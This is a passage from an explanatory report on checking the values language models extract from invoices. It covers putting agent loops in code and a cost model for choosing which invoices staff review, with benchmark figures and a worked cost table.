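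Checks on returned values can also miss omissions. If the firm asks for any remarks on the invoice and the model leaves out "Already paid by direct debit", checking the sums and dates won't reveal the omission. A text search also can't verify inferred values, such as the budget an expense belongs to, because the right answer may not appear anywhere on the page. The firm has to exempt such fields from the search or have a person check them all.

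### Keeping the loop in code

The checks help only if they run on every invoice, which is a reason not to let the model decide when to run them. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that loops, branches and the order of steps belong in ordinary code whenever a task has a known structure. In most agents, the model chooses each step and decides when the work is done. It makes those choices by sampling tokens, so each has some chance of being wrong.

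One example is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. A model running the loop might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in code goes through each page exactly once and calls the model only to write the summaries. A stronger model would skip pages less often, but writing the loop in code rules out skipping. Each call also receives a shorter prompt, because the program passes on only what that step needs.

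So the firm's code sends one invoice per call, runs all the checks, counts the retries and decides whether to pay. This prevents the model from skipping a check, though it can still misread an invoice.

Qi and colleagues built an agent this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. It completed 86.8% of the tasks in at most 15 steps each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own completed 72.1%, and the best competing system 80.4%, with up to 100 steps allowed. The competitors' scores came from a public leaderboard, and the systems probably also differed in their prompts and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from putting the loop in code.

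The argument is weaker when inputs are too varied for anyone to write the steps in advance. Qi and colleagues accept this for exploratory work such as open-ended research. Some documents in *ExtractBench Pro* pose a similar problem. In one, the number of customers in a water district depends on a diagram of pipes, a log of which valves workers later opened or closed, and a billing table on another page. Coding agents did best on the benchmark overall. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of the 100 documents without an error, compared with 56 for the best specialized extraction service. The agents wrote new programs for individual documents, for instance to straighten a scanned chart and trace its lines.

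The solar-cell database combines the two approaches. Earlier extraction programs relied on fixed text patterns and couldn't recognize "Spiro-OMeTAD" and "Spiro-MeOTAD" as the same material, so a model now reads the papers. Code then tests whether four of the extracted measurements fit a formula from physics. The formula holds for 99.6% of the model's entries, compared with 82.2% of the entries people made by hand in an older database. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the software discards entries that fail the test. The firm can divide the work the same way, using a model to read unfamiliar layouts and fixed code to check the values and release the payment.

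### Deciding which invoices a person should see

Strict checks stop some correct invoices, and each one costs staff time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes weighing the loss from accepted errors against the cost of review and the errors that reviewers leave behind. Let $q$ be the probability that an invoice record contains an error, $L$ the cost of an undetected error, $r$ the cost of a review and $m$ the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Accepting the record automatically is cheaper if

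$$qL<r+qmL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{r}{(1-m)L}$$

If a review costs €4, an undetected error costs €100 and reviewers miss 20% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the probability of an error is above 5%. For invoices on which an error would cost €1,000, that threshold falls to 0.5%, so large payments need review more often.

Suppose the checks sort 10,000 invoices into three groups. In the first, 7,000 invoices have an error rate of 0.5%. The second has 2,000 invoices with a rate of 4%, and the third has 1,000 with a rate of 30%. The options then cost:

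| Policy | Invoices reviewed | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 415 | €41,500 |
| Review the 30% group | 1,000 | 175 | €21,500 |
| Review the 4% and 30% groups | 3,000 | 111 | €23,100 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 83 | €48,300 |

Reviewing only the worst group is cheapest, although it lets more errors through than reviewing two groups.

This requires a score that separates good records from bad ones, and a model's stated confidence does so poorly. When Jin and colleagues required an error rate of at most 10% among accepted fields, stated confidence allowed them to accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields. Agreement across five runs did no better. A score that combined the legibility of the text, the value's position on similar earlier documents, rule checks and a second model's answer allowed them to accept 49% to 72%. The rule checks added little,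 because most wrong values were well formed. On real invoices, an error limit of 5% reduced the accepted share to 28%, and even 5% is far too high for payments.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for the fields in its highest confidence group, 25.8 percentage points above its average. But a threshold that works on one kind of document may fail on another. Among values that VERDICT scored at 0.90 or higher, 94.5% were right on familiar document types and 81.9% on one unfamiliar form. The firm should therefore set its threshold on some of its own labelled invoices and test it on others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

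People should also review a random sample of the accepted invoices, as Jin and colleagues say banks already must. An error that passes every check gets a high score, so the firm would miss it if it reviewed only low-scoring invoices.
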